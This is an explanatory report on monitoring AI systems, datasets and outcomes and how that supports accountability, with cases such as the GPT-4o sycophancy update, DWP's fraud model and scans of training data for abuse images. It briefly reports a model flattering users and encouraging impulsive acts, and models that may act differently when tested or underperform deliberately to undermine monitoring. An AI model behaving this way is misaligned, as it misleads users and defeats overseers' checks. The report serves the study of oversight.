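# Continuous monitoring of AI data, models and outcomes, and how it can hold developers and deployers to account

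## What continuous monitoring is and when it creates accountability

Continuous monitoring of artificial intelligence (AI) means measuring an AI system, or the data it learns from, repeatedly or without a break, so that people can notice changes or harmful patterns and act on them. The systems range from software that helps hospitals, employers and banks make decisions about people to general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task and are built into many products. Developers update these systems after release, and users find new purposes for them. An organisation is accountable when it must explain its conduct to a body that can question it, judge it and impose consequences. Monitoring can supply that body with facts, but it does not make anyone share them or act on them.

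In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then used in ChatGPT, after it had done well in the company's tests and with a small group of trial users. In general use the updated model was sycophantic. It flattered people, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive acts. Staff noticed the problem over the following weekend by monitoring usage and feedback, and they began restoring the old version on Monday. The company had no release test for sycophancy, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

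### Why tests before release fall short

A language model can answer the same question differently each time, so a test only samples its behaviour. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer once in every 100,000 replies. A tester who reads 1,000 replies has about a 1 per cent chance of seeing one. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time of the GPT‑4o update, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. If each of them sent one message a week, they would receive about 5,000 dangerous answers a week at the same rate.

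The way people use a model changes too. OpenAI wrote afterwards that people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice more than they had even a year earlier. A flattering answer can do more harm in those conversations than in one about a spreadsheet.

New settings are even harder to test for. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose systems depend on the prompt, the tools connected to them and the software around them. A developer cannot test combinations that nobody has built yet. Some models can also detect when they are being evaluated. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) note in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* that this raises the suspicion that they behave differently in tests and in use.

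Tests still matter, and the GPT-4o case was partly a failure to act on a warning from testing. Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said that the new version "felt" slightly off, but the company released it because the results from trial users looked good.

### What counts as monitoring

In a March 2026 report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST AI 800-4), Rao and colleagues define monitoring as any type of measurement of a system after it has gone into at least partial operation. They describe the measurement as only "potentially" continuous. Tracking, evaluation and plain data collection all qualify.

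To find out what practitioners do and where they struggle, NIST staff held three online workshops in April and May 2025. One drew 33 people from federal agencies, another 26 outside specialists, and the largest 157 attendees; about 200 of the participants came from outside government. The staff also read 87 papers, and two reviewers sorted the remarks and excerpts by theme. This makes the report a good catalogue of difficulties. It cannot tell anyone how many organisations monitor their systems, or how well. Rao and colleagues ended up with six categories, which overlap somewhat:

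- Functionality: does the system still work as intended? One participant asked how to detect "when a model becomes stale".
- Operations: does the service stay up and keep its speed? An example is downtime during particular kinds of task.
- Human factors: how do people and the system work together? An organisation might track the joint performance of its staff and their AI tools over time.
- Security: can attackers or ill-meaning users exploit the system? Participants also wanted to know whether a model was undermining its own monitoring, for instance by deliberately underperforming.
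- Compliance: does the system keep to laws, standards and policies? An example is checking use against the developer's acceptable-use policy.
- Large-scale impacts: does the system promote "human flourishing"? A hard case is harm spread so thinly over thousands of people that no one person could notice it.

Human factors, including sycophancy, took up a larger share of the workshop discussion than of the papers. The authors see this as a possible sign that researchers have neglected the subject.

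The NIST definition begins at deployment, so it leaves out checks on training data. Monitoring a deployed model and checking training data are hard to separate in practice, because what users do with one version often shapes the next. In the April 2025 update, OpenAI added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which measure user satisfaction, as a training signal. It suspects that this helped make the model flatter users.

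### Baselines, ground truth and false alarms

A measurement means little without a baseline, an earlier level of performance or behaviour to compare it with. OpenAI had a baseline for how much users liked the model but not for how much it flattered them. Workshop participants told NIST that organisations also need to decide in advance how large a departure from the baseline should trigger a review. Organisations need statistical tests to judge whether a departure is more than chance.

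Ground truth is the correct answer or actual outcome used to check a model's output. It often comes late, if at all. A hospital may not learn for weeks whether a patient had the predicted illness, and a bank never learns whether the applicants it turned down would have repaid their loans. There may be no agreed correct answer for a chatbot's reply to someone in distress.

A false alarm is a signal of a problem where there is none. How much false alarms matter depends on the base rate, meaning how common the problem is among everything the monitor examines. Take an invented case: a monitor scans a million conversations, of which 100 are harmful. It catches 90 of those, and it wrongly flags 1 per cent of the harmless ones. That sounds accurate, but 1 per cent of 999,900 is 9,999, so the reviewers receive 10,089 alarms and fewer than one in a hundred is real. In general, the share of alarms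 that are real is

(d × b) / (d × b + f × (1 − b)),

where b is the base rate, d the share of real cases that the monitor catches and f the false alarm rate. For half of the alarms in this example to be real, the monitor could wrongly flag only about one harmless conversation in 11,000. A stricter threshold would cut the false alarms, usually at the price of missing more of the 100 harmful conversations. The arithmetic also bears on blame, since a single alarm from a monitor like this one proves very little about what a company knew.

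### Monitoring and periodic audits

Participants in the NIST workshops asked how monitoring differs from an audit, and "Does continuous really mean continuous?" Rao and colleagues list both as open questions. People use "continuous" loosely. It describes an automatic check on every request, but many people also apply it to a weekly calculation.

A periodic audit judges a system against a law, standard or principle at one moment. Minkkinen, Laine and Mäntymäki (2022), in *Continuous Auditing of Artificial Intelligence*, call this a snapshot and warn that a system that complies on the day of the audit may not comply later, especially if it keeps learning. Monitoring instead produces a series of measurements, usually compared with a baseline, that can show when a change began. It need not assess whether the baseline was acceptable, so a hiring system that has always treated older applicants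 badly can look stable.

Continuous auditing, which accountants have worked on since the late 1980s, combines the two. Software checks a system against set criteria in nearly real time and reports deviations to an auditor. Minkkinen and colleagues applied the idea to AI and found few existing tools or frameworks that suited it directly. They also noted that continuous auditing requires constant access, so it suits an organisation's internal auditors better than independent ones. But internal auditors work for the organisation they monitor, and outside auditors see it only briefly. An outside auditor can partly make up for this by auditing the monitoring itself, checking what staff measured, which alarms went off and what anybody did about them.

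### Who can see what

Monitoring can cover training data, a model's behaviour, or outcomes for people. In a hiring system, the training data might be past decisions about applicants, the behaviour is the score the model gives each new applicant, and the outcome is who gets the job and how they fare in it. A fault can be visible in one of these but not in the others.

They also lie in different hands. Developers often know little about the settings in which customers use their models, and deployers, the organisations that put a model to work, typically lack access to the model and to details of its training and testing, as Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023), in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, describe. A public authority may get no further than asking. In September 2026 the attorney general of British Columbia said that OpenAI had refused to share the chatbot history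 of the person behind a mass shooting in the town of Tumbler Ridge that February, as Weichel (2026), in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*, reported. The province has sued the company. The usual position is roughly this:

| | Training data | Model behaviour | Outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Most of it, though outside firms may collect and label some | Its own tests, and the requests that pass through its own servers | Little beyond complaints and what deployers pass on |
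| Deployer | What the developer chooses to disclose | Inputs and outputs in its own use | Its own decisions, and some of what follows from them |
| Affected person | Almost nothing | At most the answer or decision in one case | Their own outcome, with no one else's to compare |
| Regulator | What the law or the developer's goodwill provides | The same, plus any tests it can run itself | Complaints, reports and records it can demand |

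No row is complete, because companies often build AI products on other companies' services. Cobbe, Veale and Singh give the example of exam-supervision software that a vendor sells to universities and that repackages Amazon's facial recognition. If the recognition works worse on some faces, so does the vendor's product. The university might then see a student fail an identity check, the vendor an error from a service it cannot inspect, and Amazon a stream of images with no indication of what decisions depend on them. Cobbe, Veale and Singh call the limit of each party's view the accountability horizon. An organisation generally knows which firms it deals with directly, and perhaps which firms those deal with, but may know nothing about the rest of the chain. They argue that in many cases nobody knows enough about both production and use to assess the risks reliably. Their argument is conceptual,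 and they do not measure how far the horizon extends in practice.

Secrecy accounts for part of this. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) suggests that firms keep knowledge of risks to themselves mostly to protect commercial confidentiality. It also describes a harder case, in which a risk comes from the interaction of several firms' technologies and appears only once the customer uses them. Every firm could then disclose everything it knew without revealing the risk. Privacy law is another obstacle, since activity logs may contain personal data that a company cannot lawfully share without consent. With open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, the developer does not have the logs.

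AI supply chains involve many parties. In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) started from 36 major model providers and used automated searches of more than 13,000 public documents to trace connections among about 9,700 organisations. Because it relies on public documents, their map leaves out private deals, and it is densest around the big providers. A few large providers appear in many supply chains, which gives a regulator an obvious place to start. Checks on who is buying an AI service and for what purpose would help too, though Cobbe and colleagues expect such measures to reveal only a step or two more of the chain.

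### From monitoring to accountability

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), the Dutch public-administration scholar Mark Bovens defines accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum, the person or body the actor answers to, such as a court, parliament, inspectorate or journalist. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Cobbe and colleagues later applied this definition to AI. Bovens's later paper, *Two Concepts of Accountability*, distinguishes this arrangement from accountability as a virtue, the sense in which people praise an organisation for being open and responsible.

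Some scholars define accountability as requiring only explanation and debate, but Bovens also requires at least the possibility of consequences, because without it an actor merely provides information. Those consequences need not be fines or come from the forum itself. An audit office, for example, can expose waste and leave parliament to put pressure on the minister. Publishing information is not enough, because no particular body has to examine it. OpenAI's explanation of the sycophancy episode is a borderline case. The explanation was frank and detailed, and the company risked its reputation, but OpenAI chose what to disclose and addressed the general public.

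Bovens also describes the problem of many hands, in which so many officials shape a decision that outsiders cannot tell whom to blame. One remedy is to hold the whole organisation responsible and let it determine individual responsibility internally. This works for a ministry but less well for a supply chain, where the people involved work for separate companies that may not know of each other.

The definition also implies the steps that connect monitoring to accountability. Somebody must measure the system to detect problems, and keep records at the time so that others can check the reports. Somebody must then report the problems to the forum, because it can judge only conduct that it hears about. The forum investigates by asking questions, and its judgement may lead to a correction or a penalty.

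A company can measure, detect and record problems without telling anyone. In lawsuits filed in California in September 2026, people present at the Tumbler Ridge shooting claim that OpenAI knew the chief suspect was planning the attack and made a "conscious decision" not to warn the authorities, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026). Legal duties to report are meant to make companies disclose what they find, while public databases of AI incidents try to gather what companies don't disclose.

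The chain can also fail when monitoring is regular and the results eventually become public. In 2021, the UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) began using a machine-learning model on requests for advance payments of Universal Credit, a welfare benefit. Staff review the requests that the model marks as a high fraud risk. The department was analysing the model's fairness every week because of some evidence of bias towards older claimants, according to UKAuthority's *NAO raises questions over DWP use of machine learning*, an article on a report by the National Audit Office.

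But DWP told Parliament only that its fairness results raised no "immediate concerns" and did not publish them, which Public Law Project, a legal charity, criticised in *DWP’s annual report leaves many questions about AI and automation unanswered*. An internal assessment from February 2024 had found statistically significant disparities for every protected characteristic the department analysed, including age, disability and nationality, both in whom the model referred for review and in the outcomes. The charity obtained the assessment under freedom of information rules, according to Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system*. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee concluded that the department had not done enough to understand the effects of machine learning, and DWP promised to publish its analysis of bias, according to Public Law Project's *DWP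 needs to assess bias in its automated systems says committee*.

A disparity is not proof of unlawful discrimination. Fraud may be more common in some groups of requests than in others, and in its *Universal Credit Advances Model - Fairness Assessment*, DWP questions whether equal outcomes for all groups are the right standard for this model. It also reports a median extra delay of one day for people whose requests staff reviewed and then approved. A forum could test these arguments. The Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA), which protects the rights of EU citizens in the UK, did look into possible discrimination by nationality and sought assurances from the department. It closed the matter in August 2026 with the outcome "No further action" (IMA, *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit*, 2026).

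That may have been the right decision, but neither the committee nor the watchdog ordered a change to the model, which was still in use in April 2026, according to Trendall (2026) in *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?* In its public record of the tool, *Universal Credit Advances Model*, DWP says it retrains the model if an assessment finds statistical disparities. But DWP carries out the assessment itself and decides how to respond, and it withholds the model's name and version from the public.

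## Searching training data for harmful material

Developers train general-purpose models on text and images copied from the web, far more than any staff could review. Much of the text comes from Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages that includes hate speech, false medical claims, personal details and instructions for crimes. Image collections can include photographs of child abuse. Harmful patterns are hard to remove once a model has learned them, so the best time to search is before training. Developers can search an index for particular words, match files against digital fingerprints of known illegal images, or use a classifier to score every document for harmful content.

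### Full-text indexing

Reading through a terabyte of text for every search would take hours. With an inverted index, the software reads the collection only once and records every position where each word occurs, like the index at the back of a book.

Suppose the whole collection is "the old bank raised rates and the bank closed". The entry for "bank" holds positions 3 and 8, and the entry for "closed" holds position 9. To find the phrase "bank closed", the software subtracts one from the position of "closed", which gives 8, and looks for that number under "bank". It is there, so the phrase starts at position 8. Deguchi, Kamoda and colleagues (2025), in *SOFTMATCHA*, set the procedure out formally. For a phrase of n words, w₁ to wₙ, the starting positions are

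I(w₁) ∩ (I(w₂) − 1) ∩ … ∩ (I(wₙ) − (n − 1)),

where I(w) is the list of positions of the word w, each subtraction applies to every position in the list, and ∩ keeps only the positions that all the lists share. The computer consults n lists and never rereads the text.

*Going over Fine Web with a Fine-Tooth Comb* (Altemir Marinas, Kucherenko and Kucharavy, 2025) describes such an index, built at two Swiss universities, EPFL and HES-SO. It covers the German, French, Italian and Swiss German parts of FineWeb-2, about 1.5 terabytes in all. FineWeb-2 is a collection of web text, which the SwissAI project had filtered to train its own language model. Earlier researchers had mostly worked with samples. In 2021, for instance, Luccioni and Viviano examined only 1 per cent of Common Crawl's files because their hardware was limited. A sample can show how common a problem is, but it cannot locate every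 instance and may miss a rare cluster altogether.

Indexing the German part took about eight hours, after which a search for a German phrase took less than a tenth of a second on average. The team gives two seconds as the upper limit for all searches, but in its own measurements "fuzzy" searches, which allow for misspellings, averaged 3.5 seconds in German and 2.1 in French. That is still fast enough to run lists of hundreds of terms. The index also keeps each page's web address, so an investigator can see where a passage came from.

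After a model's release, staff can use the same index to check whether a suspicious passage the model produced appears word for word in the training data. To test this, the team searched for random passages taken from the small Swiss German part of the data. The search found 99.5 per cent of the 300-word passages, in about a tenth of a second each.

Keyword searches miss some harmful text and return some that is harmless. When Altemir Marinas and colleagues searched another collection for "vaccines cause autism", the top results included pages that make the claim and a parenting site explaining that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine does not cause autism. A search for "transtrender", a derogatory word for some transgender people, brought up an essay asking readers never to use it, and an investment firm called Transtrend. The number of hits is therefore a poor measure of how much harmful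 text a collection contains.

Keyword searches also miss text that is worded or spelled differently from the query. An exact search for "how are you" does not find "how r u", and people can misspell words on purpose to avoid moderation. To find such variants, Deguchi and colleagues represent each word as a vector, a list of numbers, so that words used in similar ways have vectors pointing in similar directions. Two words match if the cosine of the angle between their vectors is at least a threshold α. To save time, their program compares the query with each word in the vocabulary once, rather than with every word in the text, and then merges the index entries of the matching words. It searched 3.4 billion words of English in under a tenth of a second.

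Looser matching can also return irrelevant phrases. In one of the paper's examples, the query "John was born in" also finds "Edward had died in". Raising α would exclude more such results, but also some useful variants. The method still compares phrases word by word, so it can miss a paraphrase with a different word order. It also requires someone to think of the query.

### Fingerprints of known illegal images

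Investigators search for abuse images using fingerprints, because they cannot find them by keyword and in most countries may not collect the images to compare them. A fingerprint, or hash, is a short code that software computes from a file. Child protection organisations keep lists of fingerprints of images they have already identified as abuse. A developer computes the fingerprint of every image in a dataset and compares it with the list, without anyone looking at the pictures.

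A cryptographic hash changes completely if a single pixel changes, so it finds only exact copies. Tools such as Microsoft's PhotoDNA compute a perceptual hash, which changes only a little when someone resizes or compresses the picture. The software reports a match when two hashes are close enough. A looser threshold catches more altered copies but also more unrelated pictures.

In 2023 researchers applied this method to LAION-5B, a public dataset of billions of images that developers had used to train Stable Diffusion and other image generators. The Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* reports that they found hundreds of known abuse images, some from mainstream social media. The researchers did not view the material but reported the matches to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), the US clearing house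 for such reports. A Canadian charity confirmed the matches where it could.

In 2025 the Canadian Centre for Child Protection announced a similar finding about NudeNet, a collection of more than 700,000 images that researchers use to build software for detecting nudity. Nearly 680 of the images, roughly one in a thousand, were ones the charity knows or suspects to be abusive material involving minors, according to its *Child sexual abuse and exploitation images identified in dataset*. More than 120 of them showed identified or known victims. The collection had been available to download since June 2019.

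The charity also found more than 250 academic works that had cited NudeNet, used it, or used a classifier trained on it. Of the 50 works it reviewed, 13 had used the dataset and 29 had relied on the classifier. Researchers who relied on the classifier may never have had an illegal file on their computers, but their tools still depended on the dataset.

Both counts are minimums, because a fingerprint search finds only material that somebody has already identified, and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection did not look for new material in NudeNet. Old datasets are worth scanning again whenever the fingerprint lists grow.

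### Classifiers that score every document

A classifier is a model that sorts items into categories after training on labelled examples. It can flag a threatening page that contains none of the words on a keyword list, and can examine material nobody has seen before. Developers can also use classifiers on users' conversations.

*Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) describes how to build a classifier that finds harmful material in training data. The researchers used GPT-4o-mini, a commercial language model, to score web pages from 0 to 5 and give a short reason for each score. Pages suitable for everyone score 0, those with stereotypes or brief mentions of self-harm score 3, and those with violent threats or instructions for crimes score 5. The researchers then trained a smaller, cheaper classifier on these examples. Each page's final score is the higher of the scores from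 this classifier and a medium-sized language model. Using the higher score catches more harmful pages but also wrongly flags more harmless ones.

Some of the models the team tried were badly oversensitive. One gave a page about home-made robotic sunglasses a 4 because it misclassified a joke about the sun as a suggestion of self-harm. Another marked Christmas worksheets for small children as "illegal activity". The team chose better models for the final scoring, but judged them largely by their agreement with GPT-4o-mini. If GPT-4o-mini misclassifies a kind of page, the classifier is likely to learn the same mistake.

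Maini and colleagues want everyone who releases a dataset to publish a "data safety report card" with it. The card shows what share of a sample received each score from 0 to 5, and how often phrases from 14 categories of harm appear per million tokens (the words and word fragments into which a model divides text). This would give readers much more detail about harmful content than a general public summary of training data. If every version of a dataset had a card, readers could also check whether the next version was worse than the first. The phrase counts need careful reading because the list includes phrases such as "mass shooting" and "credit card fraud", which also appear in news reports and advice from banks.

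Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safer Pretraining*, try to separate pages that promote harm from pages that only discuss it. They call the first kind toxic and the second topical. A guide to hiding an eating disorder is toxic, for example, and a clinic's page about treatment is topical. The Microsoft team had a language model sort 3 million English pages, a million each from Common Crawl and two collections derived from it, C4 and FineWeb:

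| Collection | Toxic pages | Topical pages |
|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 4.1% | 3.4% |
| C4 | 2.1% | 6.8% |
| FineWeb | 3.9% | 10.6% |

Keyword filters had already removed pages with hateful or sexual terms from C4 and FineWeb, but they evidently left a good deal of harmful material behind. Toxic sexual content appeared on 0.9 per cent of FineWeb pages, compared with 2.2 per cent of Common Crawl pages. Content encouraging self-harm, extreme dieting and similar behaviour was more common in FineWeb, at 1.6 per cent of pages compared with 0.9 per cent in Common Crawl.

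The percentages are estimates, because the language model that judged the pages makes mistakes. When tested on 491 pages that two experts had labelled, it found 79 per cent of the toxic pages, and 87 per cent of the pages it called toxic were toxic. It found only 61 per cent of the pages containing hate and violence, partly because it had trouble with news reports that quote hateful remarks.

The definition of harmful material matters at least as much as the accuracy of the search. Mendu and colleagues classed 0.2 per cent of Common Crawl pages as toxic hate and violence. Luccioni and Viviano had earlier found hate speech on 2 to 6 per cent, using different methods and a different definition. Neither figure means much without the rule used to classify the pages, and a developer who changes that rule between two versions of a dataset can make the data look cleaner without removing any pages.

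### Rare harms and false alarms

The worst material is much rarer than toxic text in general, so false alarms far outnumber correct detections, as in the earlier example of the million conversations. Suppose a developer has 10 billion pages, of which 1 in 100,000 is harmful, and a classifier catches 95 per cent of the harmful pages and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the rest. It would correctly flag 95,000 pages and wrongly flag about 10 million.

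| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 95,000 | 9,999,900 | 10,094,900 |
| Not flagged | 5,000 | 9,989,900,100 | 9,989,905,100 |

Fewer than 1 per cent of the roughly 10.1 million flags are correct. If reviewers spent one minute on each flagged page, the job would take about 168,000 hours, or a year of full-time work for roughly 100 people. They would spend nearly all that time reading harmless pages, and they would never see the 5,000 harmful pages that the classifier missed.

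If 4 per cent of pages were harmful, close to the share of toxic pages that Mendu and colleagues found in Common Crawl, more than 97 per cent of the same classifier's flags would be right. Because this percentage depends on how common harmful pages are, a good result on a test set full of them does not show how reliable the flags will be in a collection where they are rare.

If the developer only wants to clean the data, it can delete everything flagged without reviewing it. This removes 10 million harmless pages, or 0.1 per cent of the collection, which is usually acceptable. However, the lost pages may be concentrated in certain subjects. If the classifier confuses reports of violence with calls for it, the model will be trained on less journalism about wars and crimes.

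Reporting a person to the police, or accusing a supplier of selling illegal data, requires much better evidence. A second check can help. Suppose it examines only the flagged pages, again catches 95 per cent of the harmful ones, and wrongly passes on 1 per cent of the harmless ones. About 190,000 pages remain and nearly half are harmful, so human review becomes realistic. This calculation assumes that the two checks' errors are unrelated. Two classifiers trained on similar examples will often misclassify the same pages, so the real gain would be smaller.

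It is also hard to know how much harmful material a classifier misses. In the example, only one in 2 million unflagged pages is harmful, so reviewers could read a very large random sample of them and find nothing harmful. Developers instead have to mix known harmful pages into the data and count how many the classifier catches, but the result applies only to pages like the ones they added.

Amazon's experience in 2025 was close to the invented example. The company scanned public web data for known abuse images before training its models. Amazon told a US senator that it removed 1,098,047 possible matches and reported them to NCMEC. After human review, it concluded that 99.60 per cent of them were false positives, which leaves about 4,400 real matches.

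Amazon had deliberately chosen a loose threshold. This was sensible for removing images, because wrongly deleting a million or so does a model little harm, while missing an abuse image is serious. But Amazon sent the same unfiltered matches to NCMEC, which has to act on them. NCMEC could do nothing with the reports because Amazon gave almost no information about where the images came from, according to The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026). Amazon replied that it did not have that information because of how it sources the data. Other companies filed far fewer reports, with enough detail for NCMEC to pass on to the police. NCMEC later counted more than 12,000 reports from 2025, excluding Amazon's, of abuse material that companies said they had found in training data.

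Amazon's reports also misled the public. The form that companies use to report to NCMEC has a single box marked "Generative AI", which can mean that AI made the image or that someone found it in training data. NCMEC received 380,000 such reports from Amazon in the first half of 2025, and newspapers and politicians took them as evidence of a surge in AI-made abuse images, though none of them concerned an AI-made image. Pfefferkorn's *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* criticises Amazon for sending so many useless reports and NCMEC for its ambiguous form. NCMEC told her that the reports contained neither the file nor its fingerprint, and that it had learned of the false positives only in January 2026. Amazon could have prevented the misunderstanding by explaining its reports in a few sentences at the start.

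### Repeated checks, version records and provenance

A scan that finds nothing harmful covers a collection only as it was that day, and training data keeps changing. New crawls bring in new pages, including some written with AI models in mind. Altemir Marinas and colleagues mention Pravda, a Moscow-based disinformation network that published 3.6 million articles in 2024 and flooded web crawlers with them. The team worked on a collection made from 95 separate crawls and indexed a single crawl of 363 gigabytes in almost nine hours, so it is feasible to check each addition as it arrives.

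Training data also comes from users. OpenAI used their thumbs-up ratings in the GPT-4o update, and each item may have looked harmless, in which case a search for offensive text would have found nothing wrong. Models also produce training data. Maini and colleagues had a language model rewrite web pages to produce 100 billion tokens of new training text. Such text does not come directly from a web page, and a mistake in the instructions to the model can affect millions of documents.

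Removing harmful images from a dataset does not remove them from copies that people have already downloaded. The site that had offered NudeNet no longer has the abusive images that the Canadian Centre for Child Protection identified, but people had been downloading the dataset for six years. The Stanford Internet Observatory notes that open datasets are hard to clean or withdraw when no central body hosts the files. LAION-5B consists of links and captions, and each user downloads the pictures separately. Its publishers can delete links, but they cannot delete pictures from users' disks or make anyone retrain a model.

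To deal with harmful material discovered late, a developer needs two kinds of record. A version record describes exactly what a dataset contained at a given time. It gives each version a fixed identifier and lists the fingerprints of its files, the filters and thresholds staff applied, what they removed, and which models they trained on it. A provenance record gives each item's web address or supplier, collection date, any licence, and every later change, such as translation or rewriting. For text that a model wrote, it should also include the model's name, the instructions and the source document.

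Suppose a charity identifies a new abuse image in 2027. A developer with good version records can look up its fingerprint, see which datasets contained the image, and name the models trained on them. The provenance record shows which website or supplier the image came from, so investigators can try to have the original removed and the developer can check everything else from the same source. The developer needs to keep only the image's fingerprint and history, not the image itself. Without these records, the developer may be unable to say whether any of its models was trained on the image.

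A record of where each file came from has to start at collection, because staff often cannot reconstruct it later. Amazon could detect and delete suspicious images, but it could not tell the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) where they had come from. Origins are more likely to be missing when a developer buys data, unless the contract requires the supplier to provide the origin of each item. Even a complete record has limits, because a web address shows where a crawler found a file, but not who made it or first put it online.

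### What filtering cannot prevent

Some child safety proposals call for developers to remove all pictures of children from the training data, not only known abuse images, so that image generators cannot depict children at all. Researchers led by Ana-Maria Cretu at CISPA, a German research centre for information security, tested this idea. Koltermann (2026) describes their results in *Dataset Filtering Provides Only Limited Protection Against CSAM Generation in Text-to-Image Models* (CSAM stands for child sexual abuse material).

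The team first tried more than 20 automatic ways of detecting children in pictures. They found about 94 per cent of the images with children in them, so filtering a dataset with 100 million such images would leave about 6 million. The team then trained image generators from scratch on filtered and unfiltered data and counted how many attempts it took to get a picture of a child wearing glasses, a harmless stand-in for the illegal content. The filtered models took up to ten more attempts. That might put off a casual user, but someone determined to make abuse images would hardly notice. The stand-in may also be easier or harder to produce than the images the filter is meant to prevent, which limits what the test can show.

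Filtering also had unintended effects. When the researchers asked the unfiltered models for a "mother", the images often showed a woman with a baby. In the filtered models' images the babies disappeared, as expected, but the women also looked noticeably older. A search of the filtered dataset would not have revealed this, because the effect came from the material that had been removed.

Removing too much harmful text from training data can make a model less safe. Maini and colleagues trained one small language model on ordinary web data and another only on pages with a safety score of 0, the safest rating. They gave both models safety training and then further training on mathematics problems, because harmless extra training is known to weaken safeguards. Harmful requests succeeded 38.8 per cent of the time with the first model and 43.8 per cent with the second. The researchers think the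 second model had seen too little harmful material to learn how to respond to it. When they added rewritten versions of the milder unsafe pages, with explanations of what was wrong, the rate fell to 33.6 per cent. Adding examples of refusals and moral lessons as well lowered it to 20 per cent.

The models had only 1.7 billion parameters, which is very small by current standards, and the effect may differ in larger ones. The result still suggests that a dataset should not be judged only by how little harmful text it contains, since the dataset with less of it produced the worse of the two models.

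A screening tool finds only the kinds of harm it was built to detect, so a clean result does not guarantee that the model is safe.

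## What developers disclose about training data

Outsiders can search a training dataset only if they have access to the files. Investigators were able to find abuse images in LAION-5B and NudeNet because anyone could download those datasets. Most large developers keep their training data private, so artists, journalists, safety researchers and companies that build on a model have to rely on what the developer publishes. They can try to make the model repeat a particular passage, but a model that doesn't repeat it may still have been trained on it.

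Developers' voluntary disclosures are often vague. OpenAI said it trained its o3 and o4-mini models on "diverse datasets" that included public information from the internet and information from partners, users and human trainers. The *OpenAI Transparency Report*, from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), gave this description 0 points for data acquisition methods. The report is part of an annual index that scores large developers on 100 indicators.

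*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that companies' average transparency score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, and that training data was among the subjects they were most secretive about. Changes to the index may partly explain the fall. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that the 2025 edition made several indicators stricter and scored four companies for the first time, including DeepSeek and xAI.

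### What EU law requires

Article 53(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act requires every developer of a general-purpose model on the EU market, open or closed, to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content used for training. The duty began on 2 August 2025 for new models, and developers of older models have until 2 August 2027. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, has been able to enforce the duty, including with fines, since August 2026.

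Developers must use the Commission's template, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The template appeared in July 2025 as part of the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). The Commission wants the summaries to help copyright holders above all, but also people whose personal data developers may have used, researchers, and companies that want to know how diverse a model's data is. It tried to balance those interests against trade secrets, so the required detail varies with the source:

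| Source of data | What the developer must name | What it can describe in general terms |
|---|---|---|
| Public datasets | Each "large" dataset, with a link | Smaller datasets |
| Data licensed from rights holders | Only the medium, such as text or video | Everything else |
| Other private datasets | The main ones that are already publicly known | All others |
| Websites it crawled | Its crawlers, the collection period and the top 10 per cent of domains by amount of content | The kinds of content and website |
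| Its own users | Whether it used their data, and the medium | The products that collected the data |
| AI-generated data | Any general-purpose models on the market that produced it | Other models that produced it |

Small companies need to list only the top 5 per cent of domains or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. Developers do not have to list individual works or reveal the proportions in which they mixed their sources. They report the total amount of data by ticking one of three broad ranges. The highest range for text is "more than 10 trillion tokens", so a dataset already that large could double in size without changing the developer's answer.

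A public dataset counts as large if it makes up more than 3 per cent of all the public data of the same medium that the developer used. If a developer used public datasets containing a billion pictures of similar file size, a dataset would need about 30 million pictures to count as large. NudeNet has just over 700,000, so the developer could train on it without naming it.

Common Crawl also counts as a public dataset, so developers do not have to include its websites in their list of crawled domains. A single entry can cover a vast number of pages, so it matters which version of Common Crawl a developer used.

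A developer must publish the summary by the time it puts the model on the EU market. If further training on new data changes the summary, the developer must publish an update every six months, or sooner if the change is significant. One summary can cover several models if its content would be the same for each.

### How researchers grade the summaries

In *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) developed a way to grade the public summaries of training content for general-purpose AI (GPAI) models. They had difficulty finding the summaries because there is no central register. They tried search engines and AI search tools, then looked through models' download pages, technical reports and companies' legal pages.

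In January 2026 the researchers found no summaries from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. They found four from smaller developers and open projects, and a Microsoft document that resembled the template but did not mention the law. Many more summaries appeared around the start of enforcement. The AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reports that the team had found 39 by early August, and the lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* gives a count of 80 by early December. Two of the three researchers work at the lab, which is part of Trinity College Dublin.

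The team split the template into 242 questions, such as whether the developer links to each dataset it names. An assessor marks each answer 1, 0.5 or 0, and a second person checks the marks. Each question also has a weight from 1 to 25 for its importance. As the AI Accountability Lab's *Methodology* describes, the score is the share of available points that the summary earns:

100 × (s₁w₁ + … + sₙwₙ) / (w₁ + … + wₙ),

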